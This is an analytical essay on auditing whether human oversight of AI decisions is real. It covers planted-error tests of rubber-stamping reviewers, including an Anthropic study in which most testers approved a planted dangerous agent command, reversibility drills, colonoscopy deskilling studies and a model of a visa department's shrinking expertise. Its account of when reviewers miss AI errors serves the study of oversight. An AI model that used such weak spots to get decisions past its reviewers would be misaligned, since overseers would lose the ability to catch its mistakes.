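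He and colleagues explain that flat rates are weak evidence here because the same merge rate means something different once review becomes more lenient or a machine does it, and because reverts miss defects that nobody has found yet. They found no sudden drop in quality but couldn't rule out hidden harms. After allowing for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than the same author's other pull requests in the same month and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving the AI's work.

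The company chose to let changes bypass its human reviewers and could reverse that choice, though doing so would take many more hours of review. Whether it still controls its code depends on whether the automated reviewers, or anyone else, would catch a serious mistake, which the merge and revert rates don't measure.

### What an approval rate hides

Rubber-stamping means approving decisions without the knowledge, time or willingness to reject them. Suppose Ana and Ben work in two visa offices that use different AI systems. Each reviews 100 recommendations and accepts 98. If they never reject a correct recommendation, then:

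share rejected = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer catches

A reviewer who rejects 2% of an AI's decisions could be catching every error made by an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, or one error in ten made by an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. The approval rate alone can't show which is the case, because it depends on both the AI's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer catches.

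An auditor can find the missing number by planting errors, for example by mixing 50 invented applications into each reviewer's normal work, each with a forged bank statement and an AI recommendation to approve.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Estimated errors per 100 real recommendations | 2.2 | 20 |
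| Estimated errors accepted per 100 | 0.2 | 18 |

Ana is checking a good system, while Ben is approving a bad one's decisions without properly checking them. Five planted errors would have been too few, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would still catch all five about one time in thirteen.

The auditor should also plant correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If Ben wrongly rejects one correct recommendation in a hundred, the estimated error rate of his office's AI falls from 20% to about 11%.

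Anthropic has run a simple version of this test. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. To find out how well such approvals guard against dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which couldn't run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

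Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Since each person saw only one planted command, the test can't show whether one tester in seven was always careful or everybody was careful one time in seven. If some people are always careful, a firm could give them the important reviews. The testers weren't protecting their own work, which may have made them more careless than usual.

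With Anthropic's figures, in which users reject 3% of requests and catch 13.6% of errors, the equation implies that 22% of all requests are dangerous, which is absurd. Most rejections presumably happen for other reasons, such as users wanting the job done differently, so the overall rejection rate can't be combined with a catch rate for one kind of error.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 it made the check the default on several subscription tiers. The company was arguing for its own product, but if the result holds elsewhere, users who give up these approvals lose very little protection. Users also seem to pay more attention to larger choices, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A programmer who argues about the plan and leaves individual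 commands to the check is supervising much as a minister does, provided somebody keeps testing the check and users can change its rules.

### Reviewers who notice and keep quiet

Planted errors can miss reviewers who keep quiet for fear of legal liability. Other institutional pressures, such as daily quotas or managers who do nothing about complaints, have the same effect.

Suppose Ana catches 90% of errors in a test where objecting takes no effort. In her normal work, every rejection requires a twenty-minute written justification, so she reports only 40% of the errors she notices, and her supervisor acts on half of her reports. Her office corrects 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%, of errors. Ben notices only 10% of errors, but he reports them all and his supervisor always acts, so his office corrects 10%. Ana is nine times as likely as Ben to notice an error, but her office is less than twice as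 likely to correct it.

The auditor can find this out by planting errors without warning, under normal quotas, and following each one until somebody corrects it or the application reaches a final decision. The auditor can then ask reviewers, in confidence, which errors they noticed. If they noticed many more than the office corrected, that would suggest the problem lies with the institution and not with reviewers' attention. Airports already do part of this by projecting images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff who check luggage.

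The planted cases should be rare, because people who see an error in every third file will look harder than they normally do. If one case in 200 is planted, a reviewer who handles 400 recommendations a day would see two a day, so a test with 50 planted cases would take five weeks.

Some mistakes would go uncorrected even in this test, though the minister had not lost control of the system. She may know that it refuses genuine students and leave it alone because refusals are popular. The auditor would record that nobody corrected the errors, although the minister is getting what she wants. The students have no say, and voters who believe the system is fair have lost some of their control over her. So the auditor also has to find out who knew about an error and why they left it in place.

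## Whether lost influence could be recovered

Someone who notices that the visa system has gone wrong can fix it only if the department still has another way to decide visas, and in fifteen years it may not have one. The strongest claims about gradual disempowerment concern permanent losses of influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear such losses, and some official definitions of loss of control require the loss to be permanent.

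Calling a loss of influence permanent means claiming that people couldn't reverse it if they tried. The absence of a reversal doesn't prove this, however long it lasts, because a department that never returns to human caseworkers may be unable to, or may simply be happy with the AI. A successful return would disprove the claim. Several serious failed attempts would support it, but by then it would be too late for a warning.

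People can test whether lost influence could be recovered in parts of a society, though not in the whole of it. Engineers do something similar to find out what load would bring down a bridge. They break samples of the steel and calculate from the results what the whole bridge can bear.

### What an auditor can check now

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, all of which an auditor can look for today.

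Moon and Boudreaux, who want organisations to benchmark their "reversibility capacity", say that restoring human decision-making would depend on human expertise, institutional knowledge and what they call deliberative infrastructure, presumably the meetings and procedures through which people reach decisions together. The visa department could turn this into four yearly checks:

| What to check | How | What it could miss |
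|---|---|---|
| Time and cost of returning to human decisions | Write a detailed plan and pay an outsider to price it | Other departments may be counting on the same retired experts |
| Performance without AI | Switch the system off for a week without notice and compare the decisions with those of a normal week | Staff can work overtime for a week but not for a year |
| People still competent | Ask staff and recent leavers to decide a sample of old files unaided | Some can decide a file but can't teach anyone else to |
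| Means to withdraw | Check the supplier's notice period, who owns the records, and whether staff can read them without the supplier's software | Ministers may have the right to withdraw and not dare to use it |

The drill is the most informative check because a plan can be wrong without anyone knowing. It is also the check an organisation will want to drop as it becomes more dependent, as the hypothetical port did in its tenth year. An auditor should therefore treat a cancelled drill as a bad result.

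Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on preparation. Gruetzemacher argues that people could recover from some otherwise irreversible situations, though with great damage, if they prepared beforehand, for example by keeping physical shutdown switches for energy systems under human control. He adds that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because it would do less harm. He is mainly concerned with rogue AI, but backup supplies would also help a country that had become dependent on a perfectly obedient system.

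### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Medicine provides some of the best measurements. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

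*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors were in effect doing regular drills. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement.

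The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or very large.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. Comparing only days with and without AI would suggest that AI improved detection by about three points. But both rates were lower than before AI was introduced, although the fall on AI days wasn't statistically significant. An organisation that starts measuring after it adopts AI can therefore mistake a partial recovery for an improvement.

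Critics doubted that AI caused the fall in detection. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the team had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

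The fall remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment doesn't address the objection about workload. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after a lucky period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). In a reply to published letters, three of the researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

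In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute what the fall would mean even if AI had caused it. They distinguish errors of deference, where a doctor follows a wrong suggestion, from "skill reallocation", where doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and spend their attention elsewhere. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The practice sessions would both measure a skill and help to keep it.

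### What happens after the AI is removed

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results can't show whether they would have recovered without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they were using it, and after it was removed. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

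| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group, and suggested that the Polish effect may disappear after people stop using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results don't come from rival research groups.

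The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change between the first and last phases includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Their patients in that phase were also older and more often had symptoms, which makes the phases harder to compare.

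A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), is also evidence against a general loss of skill. Doctors who began with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But the doctors who improved could have done so for other reasons over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

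One result is worrying but has several possible explanations, and the two more reassuring results also have weaknesses. All three concern doctors who had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, and even the least experienced Norwegians had already done at least 100. Recovering a skill after some months of disuse is very different from learning it when nobody nearby has ever practised it, and we can't learn much about the second case by studying current doctors.

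### A model of a closing option

This example uses invented numbers. A visa department has 1,000 caseworkers when it hands decisions to AI. Each year 10% of the remaining caseworkers leave, and the department hires nobody. To return to human decisions, it would need 1,000 again. Three experienced caseworkers can train seven recruits in two years, so 300 can train the missing 700. The department can therefore return to human decisions within two years as long as it keeps 30% of its original staff.

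caseworkers left after n years = 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ

| Year | Caseworkers left at the end | Lost during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 |
| 4 | 656 | 73 |
| 8 | 430 | 48 |
| 11 | 314 | 35 |
| 12 | 282 | 31 |

The number drops below 300 in the twelfth year, and returning within two years is no longer possible. The yearly figures don't show this change. The department loses 31 people that year, its smallest loss so far, so a reader might even think the problem was easing.

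Ministers would have to act well before then. If they need three years to notice the problem, argue about it and start training, caseworkers will keep leaving in the meantime. Ministers must therefore begin the process in the ninth year, while there are still about 410 caseworkers.

The payroll may also overstate how many people can teach. Caseworkers who spend their days approving AI decisions may gradually lose the ability to decide a case unaided. If the share who can still do so falls by 3% a year, only 295 of the 387 caseworkers on the payroll at the end of the ninth year could teach. Because of this possible loss of skill, the evidence from colonoscopy matters, and an auditor should test caseworkers as well as count them.

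The department could still be rebuilt after the option "closes", but this becomes slower and more expensive as people leave. With 100 teachers, it could train 233 recruits, who could then help to train the rest, and be back at full strength in four years. Even a single expert could in principle rebuild it in twelve years. Recovery becomes impossible only in the sense that it would take longer than the country can manage without visas. If the country could wait four years, 90 teachers would be enough and the option would stay open until the twenty-third year. A country might manage for only days without a hospital or a water supply.

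The model also assumes that only people can teach. A good AI tutor might train recruits with hardly any experienced staff, so the 30% could shrink to almost nothing. The department would then depend on AI to end its dependence on AI, which may be fine if a different supplier provides the tutor, or if somebody can still check whether the recruits have learned to decide cases well.

### Skills without the power to use them

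A country could keep all its skills and still be unable to return to human decision-making, because the people who want to return lack the power to bring it about. Moon and Boudreaux mention theories in which people lose political standing, along with skills and institutions, once human decision-making has eroded far enough.

People have regained influence years after losing it. In August 1980, strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard forced Poland's communist government to accept independent trade unions. The government imposed martial law in 1981 and later banned the strikers' union, Solidarity. After more strikes in 1988, it agreed to talks, which led to partly free elections in June 1989. Changes in Moscow also helped a great deal.

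The case shows that people can recover influence that seemed permanently lost. But the strikers had leverage because the government needed the ships and coal they produced, and AI may remove that leverage. Past recoveries are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that people could reverse gradual disempowerment. An auditor could list the means people used in a dozen past recoveries, such as strikes, tax refusal or soldiers refusing to shoot, and check every few years which of these would still work.

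### Where to set a warning level

No single resignation ends the visa department's ability to return. The ancient paradox of the heap has the same structure. The word "heap" has no exact boundary. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that you could keep taking grains until one was left and still call it a heap.

The vagueness of "lost" doesn't prevent measurement. An auditor can report that 430 caseworkers are left, or that a drill reached 40% of normal output, without saying when people have "lost" the ability to return. Vagueness becomes a problem when a measurement has to trigger action. A parliament that promises to intervene when the loss becomes serious has to pick a threshold, and the concept of loss gives no reason to choose 41% over 42%. The parliament can still have good reasons to choose 41% over 10%, as the visa model shows.

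Measurement error is a reason to set the alarm level higher. Suppose the auditor estimates the share of competent staff by testing a sample, and the estimate is typically about three points off. If the last safe moment to act comes when the share is 41%, an alarm set at 41% will fail to sound at that moment about half the time. An alarm set at 47% will fail only about one time in forty, but ministers will have to act about fifteen months earlier than they would with perfect information.

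That seems minor for one department, but false alarms add up. Suppose a government tracks 100 skills, five of which are actually close to the point of no return. A test that catches nearly all of those five but also flags a tenth of the other 95 would raise about 14 alarms, two-thirds of them false. After a few years, ministers might stop reading the alarms.

How many false alarms to accept depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If an unnecessary training programme costs £20 million and losing the skill would cost £980 million, the government should act whenever the chance of losing it is above 2%:

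chance needed to justify acting = 20 / (20 + 980) = 2%

Anyone who treats permanent disempowerment as infinitely bad would get a threshold of zero and would have to oppose all delegation with any risk of it, even the use of a spell-checker. That rule can't guide decisions. A government has to assign the loss a finite value, and people will disagree more about that value than about the arithmetic.

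Several warning levels are better than one because the early responses can be small. At 60%, the department could run an extra drill. At 47%, it could start hiring trainees, and at 41%, it could stop automating further work. A false alarm at the first level would mean a difficult week, and the drill would show whether the alarm was right.

### When the figure becomes a target

Once a government publishes a recoverability score and judges departments by it, managers have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way. They can hold the drill in the quietest week of the year, keep retired caseworkers on a register of "available experts", or train staff on the kinds of file that appear in the test. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control.

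The adenoma detection rate may also be becoming a less reliable indicator. It was a good one because a doctor who finds more adenomas has usually looked more carefully. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to *Endoscopy*, the extra adenomas found with current AI are mostly tiny ones already in view, and the value of finding them is unclear. Doctors could raise their rate this way without preventing more cancer, and the letter warns of "potential gaming". It also notes that in the Japanese study, doctors without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors with it. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it is a reason to distrust a rising rate.

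The Norwegian measure largely avoids the tiny growths because it counts only those of 5 mm or more. But doctors estimate the size by eye, so a doctor under pressure could round 4 mm up to 5.

An auditor can make gaming harder by choosing the date of the drill, changing the test files every year, and using former staff as examiners. The auditor can also keep some checks unpublished and compare their results with the official score. If the official score rises while the hidden checks stay flat, managers are probably gaming the score. Citizens can't verify unpublished results, so the auditor could publish each hidden check after a few years and replace it with another.
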